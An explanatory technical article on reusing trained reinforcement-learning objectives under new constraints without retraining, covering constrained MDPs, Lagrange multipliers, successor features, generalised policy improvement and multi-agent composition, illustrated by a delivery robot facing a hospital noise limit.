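# Reusing learned objectives under new rules without retraining, and where it fails

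## Rewards, constraints and what can be reused

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. Training is often slow and expensive, which is a problem when somebody adds a rule after the training has ended.

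Suppose engineers train a delivery robot for speed, and the city council then orders it to keep quiet near a hospital. The streets are the same, the motors respond as before, and customers still want their parcels soon. What the robot must relearn depends mostly on what training stored in its memory, and partly on what sort of change the new rule makes.

### The task before any rule

The usual formal description of such a job is a Markov decision process. It has states (such as the robot's position, speed and battery charge), actions (turn, brake, accelerate) and dynamics, which are the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the reward for each action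 in each state, perhaps −1 for every second on the road and +100 on delivery. The process also has a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as $10 \times 0.9^3$, or 7.29.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it, is the expected discounted total of reward from a state onwards:

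$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\bigr],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ throughout.

The related function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ also fixes the first action. The average of $V^{\pi}$ over the robot's possible starting places is a single score, $J(\pi)$, and ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest score. Reward covers only one step, while value covers everything that follows, so a side street that earns the robot no reward still has a high value if it leads straight to the customer.

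### Adding a rule

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. For the hospital order, the cost could be 1 for every second of loud driving within 200 metres of the building and 0 everywhere else. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of that cost. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

with one such condition for each rule. There may be no policy that meets them all. If the depot stands next to the hospital and the motor has no quiet setting, neither training nor clever reuse will help.

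The limit applies to an expected total, so individual trips can exceed it. Without discounting, a limit of three loud seconds per trip permits a robot that is silent on nine trips and loud for thirty seconds on the tenth. Kushwaha and colleagues separate such limits from requirements that must hold at every step, such as a robot arm's maximum torque, where a single violation can ruin the hardware. Engineers can in theory express an every-step rule by making any violation lead to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty, but in practice they often put a separate filter between the policy and the motors.

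### The multiplier as the price of a rule

The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes a Lagrangian as a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint functions, with one multiplier for each constraint. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which is to choose the policy that maximizes $L$ while choosing $\lambda$ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, $L$ is smallest when $\lambda$ is zero, which removes the constraint term, so only policies that obey the limit can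 be optimal.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, which leaves an ordinary problem with the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. Any method that handles ordinary rewards will then handle the rule too.

Suppose the robot can take a short route past the hospital, which gives a reward of 10 and makes six loud seconds, or a silent detour, which gives a reward of 7. The limit is an average of three loud seconds. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per loud second, the short route is worth $10 - 6\lambda$ and the detour 7, so the robot prefers the short route when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and the detour when it is above 0.5. The best lawful policy takes each route half the time, for an expected reward of 8.5 and an expected three loud seconds. The multiplier $\lambda$ is then 0.5, which means that each further loud second the council permits, up to a limit of six, raises the best attainable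 reward by 0.5. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore interpret the multiplier as a "price".

Engineers can set the penalty weight $\lambda$ by hand, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes some did when teaching humanoid robots complex movements. More often, an algorithm adjusts it during training by adding a small multiple of $J_c(\pi) - d$, so $\lambda$ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays below it. For the searches over $\lambda$ and the policy to meet at the right answer, choosing $\lambda$ first and the policy second must give the same best score as the reverse order. The 2019 paper shows that it does, a result known as zero duality gap.

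At the correct multiplier of 0.5, both routes are worth 7, so the penalised reward gives no reason to mix them. A robot that optimises it may take the short route every time, at twice the permitted noise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that the right multiplier does not by itself determine the right policy, because many policies can tie under it and some of them break the rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding a suitable term to the objective, such as a bonus for randomness in the choice of action, removes the ties, provided that the limits leave some slack. Without such a term, reusing the multiplier does not guarantee that the robot will obey the rule.

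The blog post also shows that under a constraint the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary decision process always has one policy that is best from every start, with no randomness needed. Its example has two places, and only the next step counts. The agent earns a task reward and a second tally, and the expected value of the tally may not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right stays there and earns 1 on both. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right for +1 on the task and −1 on the tally. If half the starts are on the left, an agent there may always move. If three quarters are, it must stay two times out of three, and if all are, it may never move. A policy stored from a constrained problem may therefore suit only the mixture of starts it was computed for.

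### What training can leave behind

Training can produce reusable reward functions, value functions, policies and skills. They differ in how much of the original situation they encode.

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, this is because the reward is independent of the dynamics. The robot's reward of −1 per second, for example, is the same in any city and under any noise order. But to act under the new rule, the robot has to optimise again, by planning if it has a model of the streets and of its own motor, or by new trials if it has none.

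This holds only if the reward doesn't already include a penalty for breaking a rule. If the engineers had folded an older rule into the score and kept only the sum, $r - \lambda c$, they might not be able to reuse it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that such a reward may not carry over to new dynamics or new constraints, because the penalty weight $\lambda$ reflects the old ones. Methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour have the same problem when that behaviour was already constrained by rules.

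A value function depends on the reward, the dynamics and the policy that the robot was following, so its values may be wrong if any of them changes. For example, the street past the hospital has a high value because it is quick, and that value does not reflect noise. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that a network trained on a penalised reward learns the dynamics and the penalty together, so the whole network must slowly adapt after a large change in the multiplier. One remedy they discuss is to estimate future reward and future cost separately and apply the multiplier only when choosing an action. A new multiplier then requires no new estimates, though a new cost function still does. Successor features extend this separation by storing the expected totals of chosen measured quantities. All of these estimates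 assume that the robot continues with a stored policy, which a new rule may give it reason to change.

A policy alone gives the robot actions but not the reasons for them. If the policy always goes straight on at the hospital, the robot can't tell from it whether turning left would add ten seconds or ten minutes. Several stored policies are more useful than one, since the robot can switch to a quiet one if one of them happens to be quiet.

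A skill, technically called an option, is a policy with a condition for starting and a condition for stopping, such as one for crossing a bridge or climbing a kerb. When a rule closes a street, the robot can chain its skills in a different order. But reordering skills doesn't change the policy within each one, so if the skill for driving down Hospital Street is loud from end to end, reordering won't make it quieter.

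A robot with a clean reward and a good model doesn't need to relearn anything if someone can write a cost function for noise and the model accounts for noise. If the robot has only a single fast policy, it may have to relearn most of the job.

### Four ways to edit the rules

| Edit | For the robot | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a limit | Fewer loud seconds per trip | The number $d$ |
| Adding a kind of rule never measured before | The first order about noise | A new cost function, with its own limit and multiplier |
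| Repealing a rule | The noise order lapses | One cost function drops out |
| Changing the task under fixed rules | Fast delivery earns more | The reward $r$ |

Changing a limit is the simplest edit, because every stored estimate of noise remains correct. If the council cuts the limit in the two-route example from 3 to 1.5, the robot can use the totals it already has to work out that it should take the short route on a quarter of its trips instead of half. Girstl and colleagues also distinguish changing a limit from changing the cost function. They note that earlier methods let a user change the limit without retraining as long as the cost function stays fixed, while theirs accepts a new cost function but needs some further training.

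A new kind of rule may require information the robot never stored. Sometimes an engineer can compute the quantity the rule limits from old measurements, such as loudness from speed and motor load. If loudness also depends on the road surface, and the robot never recorded the surface, someone has to take new measurements.

Setting the multiplier to zero repeals a rule if the robot kept reward and cost separate. If it kept only their sum, nobody can subtract the penalty without knowing what it was. A robot that spent its training avoiding the hospital has also seldom driven the streets around it, so its value estimates there are little better than guesses, and it may keep avoiding those streets long after the rule is repealed.

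I think changing the task is the edit most likely to cause an unnoticed violation, because the rule has not changed.

Suppose that fast delivery becomes more valuable and the short route now earns 13. With the old multiplier of 0.5, the short route is worth $13 - 3 = 10$ after the penalty, against 7 for the detour. The robot therefore always takes the short route and makes 6 loud seconds per trip, above the limit of 3. The correct multiplier is now 1. A multiplier depends on the task, the limit and the dynamics, so a robot that reuses it on a new task can violate a limit that hasn't changed.

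None of these edits changes the dynamics. Snow on the roads would change them, and it could make value functions, policies and skills unreliable even if every rule stayed the same.

### What counts as retraining

Reuse without retraining means that no learned weights, the numbers that training sets in a network or table, change after the new rule is introduced. The robot may still choose among stored policies, combine stored values in new proportions, search for a better multiplier, or plan a route with a stored model. It may not drive around the hospital for a week and adjust its value network to the results. This restriction is useful for safety rules because a robot that learns a noise limit by trial and error may exceed the limit while learning.

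In its looser sense, "zero-shot" means only that there is no further training on the new task or rule, but researchers often use the term more narrowly. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also rule out planning and substantial computation, on the ground that planning produces behaviour that the learned representation did not already encode. Their strictest category is "instant extraction", where the effort of finding a policy does not grow with the number of stored behaviours. Searching a library of policies is zero-shot in the looser sense but is not instant extraction, and they leave open at what point such a search stops being zero-shot under their definition.

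The method of Girstl and colleagues falls just outside even the looser sense because it still requires some training. It separates predictions of where the agent will go from a small matrix that turns those predictions into costs. When the cost function changes, the method fits the matrix again to new data, which takes much less work than training a whole value network.

Ruling out retraining also limits what the robot can do. If every stored policy takes it past the hospital at full throttle, it can't make a quiet trip by choosing among them. It might find a quiet trip by planning, if the stored model covers slow driving. Otherwise it must either break the limit or leave the parcel at the depot.

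## Pricing stored policies under a new objective with successor features

Successor features let a robot work out which of its stored policies best suits a new rule without test-driving each one. While the robot learns a policy, it also learns how much of each measured quantity that policy will produce, such as parcels delivered and noise made. When the objective changes, the robot multiplies those amounts by the new weights and adds them up to score each policy. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and gave the example of a firm whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

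### From features to values

At every step the robot records a list of measurements $\phi(s,a,s')$, which researchers call features. Here the list has two entries, the parcels delivered in that step and the noise made. An objective is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

Weights of (1, 0) count only parcels. Weights of (1, −1) also subtract one parcel's worth of reward for each unit of noise. Any single task's reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, because the designer can include that reward among the features. This form becomes restrictive when a later task has a reward that no weighting of the recorded features can produce.

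If $\phi_t$ stands for the features at step $t$, the value of an action is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_0^{\top}w + \gamma\,\phi_1^{\top}w + \gamma^2\phi_2^{\top}w + \dots\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\bigr]^{\top}w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken out of the expectation, leaving the successor features, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$. These are the expected totals of each measurement when a robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They depend on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the weights.

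Successor features follow the same recursion as an ordinary value function. The total from the current state is this step's features plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next state. Any method that learns values can therefore learn successor features by treating each feature as a reward. They extend Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often a fixed policy will visit each state.

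### Choosing among three stored policies

Suppose the robot has three policies in its library. From the depot, their expected totals of parcels and noise are (10, 8) for A, (6, 1) for B and (2, 0) for C.

| Policy | Parcels | Noise | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, −1) | Score at (1, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −30 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before the council cares about noise, the robot should use A. With a penalty of 1 per unit of noise, A, B and C score 2, 5 and 2, so it should use B. The best policy changes from A to B at a penalty of 4/7, where both score about 5.4, and from B to C at a penalty of 4. If the council repeals the rule, the noise weight returns to 0 and A is best again.

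Nobody needs to have foreseen the noise rule when the robot learned its policies, but the robot must have recorded noise.

### Switching policies on the way

In the example above, the robot picks one policy at the depot and keeps to it. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) lets it choose again at every step. In each state the robot scores every action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

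$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

A robot makes a round with two stops, the first in the north of the city and the second in the south. At each stop it can use the main road or a lane. The main road earns 5 in the north and 1 in the south, and the lane earns 1 in the north and 5 in the south. One stored policy always uses the main road and the other always uses the lane, so each earns 6 in total.

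In the north, the highest of the four scores is 5 + 5 = 10, for taking the main road now and following the lane policy afterwards. In the south, the lane scores highest. The robot earns 10 without any new training, although neither stored policy earns more than 6. Gains like this appear when different stored policies are best in different places. If one policy is best everywhere, GPI reduces to the ordinary improvement step that most reinforcement learning methods already use.

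### Why the result is never worse than the library

If the stored totals are exact, the robot can take the GPI action once and then follow whichever stored policy scored that action highest. It will collect at least as much reward as any stored policy would from the same state, because each policy's own first action was among the options.

If the robot uses GPI for two steps before settling on a stored policy, it faces the same choice at the second state, and by the same argument, choosing by GPI there cannot lower the total. The same is true of each further GPI step. With discounting, the contribution of rewards after $n$ steps approaches zero as $n$ grows, so using GPI at every step cannot lower the total either.

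Real estimates have errors. If every stored value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, Barreto and colleagues prove that

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss can be as much as 40 times the largest error. Taking a maximum also favours overestimates, since the policy whose value is most overestimated may determine the action. In their first experiment, Barreto and colleagues dealt with this by continuing to train whichever estimates had determined the last action. A robot that isn't allowed to retrain can't correct its overestimates this way.

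### How far the result is from the best policy

A second theorem compares GPI with the best policy for the new task. Suppose that each stored policy is optimal for its own old weights $w_j$, and let $\phi_{\max}$ be the greatest length of the feature list at any step. Then

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Bigr),$$

where $Q^{*}$ is the best attainable value under the new weights $w$.

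The proof uses the stored policy whose old weights are closest to $w$. At any step, the old and new rewards differ by at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_j\rVert$. Summed over all discounted steps, the difference is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount. The bound includes this sum twice, once because the two tasks have different optimal values and once because the stored policy is now evaluated on the new reward instead of the old one. GPI does at least as well as that stored policy, apart from the error term.

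The bound therefore formalises the intuition that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has already solved. Engineers could in principle spread their training tasks across the space of weights, so that every likely objective is close to one with a stored policy.

The theorem's bound is weak for heavy new penalties, unless the library already holds a policy trained under a similar penalty. Every policy's value lies within $\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert/(1-\gamma)$ of zero, so no policy can fall short of the best by more than twice that amount. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only when some stored $w_j$ is closer to $w$ than the zero vector is. Suppose every stored policy was trained on parcels alone, with weights (1, 0), and the estimates are exact. The theorem's limit on the loss is then about 71% of the trivial one for new weights of (1, −1), and about 98% for (1, −5).

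### The early experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested successor features with a simulated agent that crossed four rooms to reach a goal, picking up objects by passing over them. The 12 objects belonged to three classes. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters set a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for 250 tasks in total. The successor-feature agents achieved more than twice the average return of a method that sometimes follows old policies while it learns a new one. That method achieved about twice the return of standard Q-learning, which started afresh on each task. Because the agents also kept learning during each task, the result is evidence of faster learning, not of transfer without training.

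Some of the agents learned their features from data that Q-learning had gathered in the first 20 tasks. They reached good performance sooner than the agent with exact features. The researchers suggest this is because the learned features were nonzero in most places, which gave the agents more to learn from than the exact features, which are zero until the agent touches an object.

In the second test, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach a target. It trained on four of 12 targets, and its performance on the other eight improved as well. Its features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the measurements that the unseen tasks needed. The test therefore showed transfer to new weightings of those distances, but not to tasks that depend on a different kind of quantity.

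Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, moved the object-collecting task into a three-dimensional room. The agent saw only images from its own viewpoint and collected televisions, balls, hats and balloons, each type with its own reward. It trained on tasks with positive rewards and then faced nine new tasks with positive rewards, negative rewards or both. The researchers used the training tasks' rewards as features, so the successor features are ordinary value functions, one for each pairing of a stored policy with a training task.

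One version of the agent learned no new policy and only fitted the new task's weights to the rewards it received. It behaved well almost immediately, while the competing agents had to learn by trial and error. On some tasks, those agents eventually matched or outperformed it.

A second version also trained a new policy for each task. When all the rewards were positive, this added almost nothing. When some were negative, the second version eventually did better than the first, and GPI came to select the new policy most of the time. This matters for rules because a prohibition amounts to a negative weight. Policies trained to fetch objects gave the agent a good start at avoiding objects, but a policy trained for avoidance did better.

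The agent also had to touch the unwanted objects to learn that they now carried a penalty. Engineers who write a rule themselves can set its weight directly, so the robot doesn't have to break the rule to learn the weight.

### Objectives that the features do not cover

Suppose the council now forbids the robot to film people. Policies A, B and C have totals for parcels and noise but none for filming. An engineer can add a third weight for filming, but there is no total to multiply it by, so the robot will still score the policies at 10, 6 and 2, even if A films nobody and C films people all afternoon.

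The failure can go unnoticed. Barreto and colleagues note that an agent can detect a changed task by comparing the reward it receives with the reward its features predict. For filming, this works only if somebody scores the footage while the robot drives. Before engineers can evaluate the stored policies under the rule, they need measurements of how much each one films.

When the new reward is close to something the features can express, the damage is limited. Barreto and colleagues extended the bound in 2018 to any reward $r$ under the same dynamics. Let $r_i$ be a reward that the features can express, chosen as near to $r$ as possible, and let $r_j$ be the rewards of the stored tasks. The loss is then at most

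$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\lVert r - r_i\rVert_{\infty} + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert_{\infty} + \epsilon\Bigr),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\infty}$ is the largest difference at any single step. The first term is the price of the missing features. If each act of filming carries a penalty of 5 and neither parcels nor noise helps to predict it, that term alone allows a loss of 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. The best stored policy was only ever worth 10.

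The researchers tested a mild case of this. They retrained the agent on tasks that gave the third and fourth object types the same reward, so that its features did not distinguish between the two, and then tested it on tasks where the two rewards differed. Performance fell on some tasks, but generally not by much. The agent could still see and collect both kinds of object, so this is weak evidence about rules that concern something the features leave out entirely.

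Even complete features don't guarantee good behaviour. Barreto and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which every training task gives only negative rewards for touching objects. The features would still cover every possible combination of rewards, including positive ones, but the best policy in each training task would be to stand still. A library of such policies would be little use for a new task that rewards collecting the objects. The paper leaves open how to choose a set of policies that serves every reward well.

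Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, name two general limits of successor features. Somebody must define the features beforehand, and although the method evaluates old policies quickly, it doesn't directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. The paper instead builds on forward-backward representations, whose features are learned from experience.

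### One network for many policies

A library of three policies gives GPI few options. Universal successor features replace the separate entries with one network that takes a policy code $z$ as an extra input. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, write its output as $\psi(s,a,z)$, so the value of policy $z$ under weights $w$ is $\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}w$. A task's weights can serve as the code for the policy that suits it. After training on a range of tasks, the network can estimate totals for policies between the ones it trained on, and GPI can then consider those policies too.

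The extra candidates add risk because the network interpolates their totals. The comparison picks the highest total, even if it is an overestimate for a policy that the robot has never practised.

*Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) reduces this risk. It derives lower and upper bounds on the best attainable value for new weights that are combinations of the training weights. At test time, the method uses these bounds to limit errors in the value estimates before GPI compares them. It outperformed ordinary GPI in two simulated control tasks and a three-dimensional environment with visual observations.

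The word "constrained" in the name refers to the value estimates. The method sets no limit on noise or any other cost, so a robot with very accurate estimates will still make as much noise as its objective makes worthwhile.

### When the dynamics change

Like other stored values, successor features become unreliable when snow covers the roads, under the old weights as well as the new.

Nikulski and colleagues handle some such changes by treating the dynamics like the reward. They write the probability of each next state as a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $p$ that describe the present conditions, such as the wind or the grip of the road. Their robust successor features combine with both sets of weights, so the agent can account for new conditions and a new objective together. But the calculation applies the new dynamics exactly only to the first step. Later steps still follow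 the conditions under which the agent learned those features.

They also bound the loss. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on how far the next-state probabilities under a stored policy's conditions differ from the new ones, adding up the differences over all next states. One part of the bound needs only a single stored policy with similar dynamics and a similar objective. Another part depends on the largest $\kappa$ in the library, because any stored policy may decide the next action, including one learned under very different conditions. That part is

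$$\frac{2\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\max \kappa.$$

The cube makes this part of the bound grow quickly. With a discount factor of 0.9, this part alone exceeds the largest loss any policy could have once $\kappa$ passes about 0.011, which takes a change in conditions that moves little more than half a percent of the probability from some next states to others. In practice, the theorem therefore gives no assurance about a snowy day, although the method may still do well on one.

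The method did fairly well in an experiment on a three-by-four grid, where one exit was worth +1, another was worth −1, and each step carried a small penalty. Each move went in the intended direction with a set probability and otherwise slipped sideways. The agent trained on four combinations of step penalty and slip probability and was tested on 620. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features.

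The comparison has two limitations. The researchers gave the agent the true weights for both reward and dynamics, which an agent on a real road would have to estimate. The universal successor features had no input for the dynamics, so they could not adapt to slipping.

The accuracy score also treats all squares alike. A wrong move next to the −1 exit counts the same as a harmless detour, though it would matter far more for a safety rule. A version of the method trained only on changes in slipping had the largest value errors of all the agents tested, yet it still chose the right action 91.3% of the time. An agent can choose the right action despite bad value estimates as long as the order of the actions stays the same, but applying a rule that limits a total requires the total itself to be right.

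### When several agents recombine separately

The guarantee for GPI assumes one decision-maker. A fleet of robots breaks this assumption because each robot is part of the others' environment. Zhao and Li prove in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) that if each member of a team applies GPI to its own library, the team can do worse than if it had kept to a stored policy.

Their example has two agents that each choose action 0 or action 1, twice. Each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the stage of the game, but the second stage depends on whether their first choices matched. After applying the weights, the rewards are:

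| Stage | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, after matching choices | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, after different choices | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best stored policy, agent 1 begins with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1. Both then take action 0, and the team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

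Now each agent looks for an improvement on its own. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will take action 1 as before, and values action 0 at 33 + 101 = 134 against 84 for action 1. It therefore keeps action 0. Agent 2 assumes that agent 1 will take action 0, and values action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 against 153 for action 1, so it switches to action 0. The choices now match, so agent 1 can earn only 60 in the second stage instead of 101, and the team ends with 268.

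Agent 1's value of 134 was correct while its partner followed the stored policy, but it was out of date once the partner stopped following that policy. A central planner that applied GPI to pairs of actions would have found the best possible result, 321.

Zhao and Li describe the outcome, worth 268, as worse than every policy in the library, but the library in their printed example also includes a policy worth only 213. Removing that policy would not change the agents' choices, and the outcome would then be worse than every remaining policy.

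Synchronised composition is the remedy they prove safe. In each state, the whole team switches to the stored joint policy with the highest value from that state. Each agent's partners then behave as they did when the team learned that policy, so the values stay correct and the single-agent proof still holds. This limits the team's flexibility, because it can only do things that some stored joint policy does. For example, one robot can't hurry while another keeps quiet unless the library contains that combination.

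Separate choice is useful when no agent's actions affect another's movements or rewards, because the agents' stored values then cannot become outdated. Zhao and Li tested both rules on a five-by-five grid where two agents collected resources from the same area. When both agents headed for the same square, a conflict blocked one of them with a probability that the researchers varied.

| Chance of blocking | Separate choice | Synchronised | Learned composer | Retrained |
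|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

The "learned composer", the paper's own method, is a further network that decides which stored policy each agent should follow. It trains on a range of objectives before deployment and needs no further training for a new one. The last column shows results for agents that trained from scratch on the final task.

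Stale values appear to be only one cause of the fall from 38.77 to 7.07. Another is that the researchers deliberately left blocking out of the features, although each blocked move carried a penalty of 2. The agents would therefore have underestimated the penalty for collisions even with perfect knowledge of each other's plans.

The same omission also makes the synchronised rule fail. When Zhao and Li added a policy that sends both agents to the contested spot, the rule's score when blocking was certain fell from 31.24 to 7.08. The better policies were still in the library, but the rule chose the new one because it was predicted to collect more resources and the features did not include its penalties. Similarly, if a single robot's features omit filming, adding a fast policy that films everybody can make its behaviour worse, even though a larger library should never hurt according to the theorem.

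In a larger test, the researchers simulated traffic signals at 196 junctions on a Manhattan grid. The features measured queues, waiting, pressure and speed, and the objective was a weighting of the four. When every junction had the same weights, separate choice scored 2,009, the synchronised rule 1,993 and the learned composer 2,165. With the composer, 518 vehicles finished their trips, compared with 368 under separate choice and 356 under the synchronised rule. When each junction had its own weights, separate choice scored 1,515, the synchronised rule 1,527 and the composer 1,650.

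The two fixed rules came within 1% of each other both times, with a different one ahead each time, and Zhao and Li draw no conclusion from their order. Traffic at one junction affects the next, so the conditions for stale values were present, but performance did not collapse as it did on the grid. The synchronised rule did get worse with a larger library, falling from 2,032 with one stored policy to 1,993 with five, which could not happen with exact values. The composer did best throughout, but it had extra training on the kind of objective it would face, and no theorem guarantees it a minimum performance on other kinds.

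### When no stored policy is acceptable

GPI is guaranteed to do at least as well as every policy in the library, but if all of those policies break a new rule, GPI may break it too. Suppose the council bans noise completely and the robot has only policies A and B. If an engineer sets the penalty at 100 per unit of noise, A scores −790 and B scores −94. GPI will score at least −94, as the theorem guarantees, but if it finds nothing better than B, the robot will break the ban on every trip.

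The guarantee also covers only the weighted score, not its parts. At weights of (1, −1), policy B scores 5 with one unit of noise. A combined policy that delivers 12 parcels and makes 7 units of noise also scores 5, so it would satisfy the guarantee.

A heavy penalty does limit the noise when the library includes the silent policy C, which scores 2 whatever the penalty. If no policy can deliver more than 10 parcels and the penalty is 100 per unit of noise, a combined policy that scores at least 2 can make at most (10 − 2)/100 = 0.08 units of noise.

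That calculation assumes the estimates are exact. If the noise estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1 units, the scores can be wrong by up to 10, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the theorem then allows a loss of up to 200. This raises the limit on noise from 0.08 to 2.08 units, twice what B makes. A heavier penalty barely lowers the limit, because it multiplies the error along with the noise, so the limit never falls below 2 units.

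The engineer also has to choose the penalty, but the council is more likely to state a limit. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) extends GPI to handle limits by estimating the multiplier each one requires.

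## Adding a safety limit to a library of policies

A city council can cap noise at four units per round without deciding how many parcels a unit of noise is worth. SFT-CoP, the method in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, estimates that number from the policies already in the library so that generalised policy improvement (GPI) can use it.

The robot uses the successor features of each stored policy $\pi_i$ to compute two totals for the new task, the expected reward $Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w_r$ and the expected cost $Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w_c$. With an estimate $\tilde\lambda$ of the multiplier, it then applies GPI to the combined score:

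$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\;\bigl\{Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\tilde\lambda\,Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a)\bigr\}$$

The paper uses a safety score instead of a cost and requires the total score to stay above a threshold, which is the same condition with the signs reversed.

### Estimating the multiplier from the library

The exact multiplier depends on the best policy for the new task within the safety limit. The robot doesn't have that policy, and finding it would require the training that transfer is meant to avoid. SFT-CoP instead searches for the best mix of stored policies, choosing each policy with a fixed probability. The mix's expected reward and cost are weighted averages of the stored policies' expected rewards and costs, which the robot can already compute.

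The algorithm starts with $\lambda=0$ and repeats two steps. It finds the stored policy $i$ with the highest combined score from the current state, $V_r^{\pi_i}-\lambda(V_c^{\pi_i}-d)$, and then adjusts the multiplier according to how far that policy is above or below the limit $d$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(V_c^{\pi_i}-d)\bigr)$$

The update above comes from differentiating the Lagrangian, and it differs from the one printed in the paper. The printed update has the reward value where the derivative has the value of the constrained quantity, and the same slip appears in the main text, the algorithm and the proof. It would change the multiplier according to how much reward a policy earns, regardless of how much noise the policy makes. The corrected update converges to the right multiplier for the library if the step size $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough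 that the step sizes still add up to infinity.

The three stored policies have parcel and noise totals of (10, 8) for A, (6, 1) for B and (2, 0) for C. With a noise cap of 4 and a step size of 0.1, the algorithm first picks A, which is 4 units over the cap, so $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.4. A still scores highest, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.8. B then scores highest and is 3 units under the cap, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.5. With shrinking steps, $\lambda$ settles at 4/7, where A and B score the same.

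### Two caps on noise

Under the cap of 4, the best mix uses A for 3/7 of the rounds and B for 4/7. On average, it makes exactly 4 units of noise and delivers about 7.7 parcels.

If the council lowers the cap to 0.5, the best mix is half B and half C, which delivers 4 parcels. The multiplier rises from 4/7 to 4. A robot that kept the old penalty would still choose between A and B, both of which exceed the new cap. With a penalty of 4 under the old cap, the robot would choose B or C and stay within the cap, but it would deliver at most 6 parcels instead of an average of 7.7.

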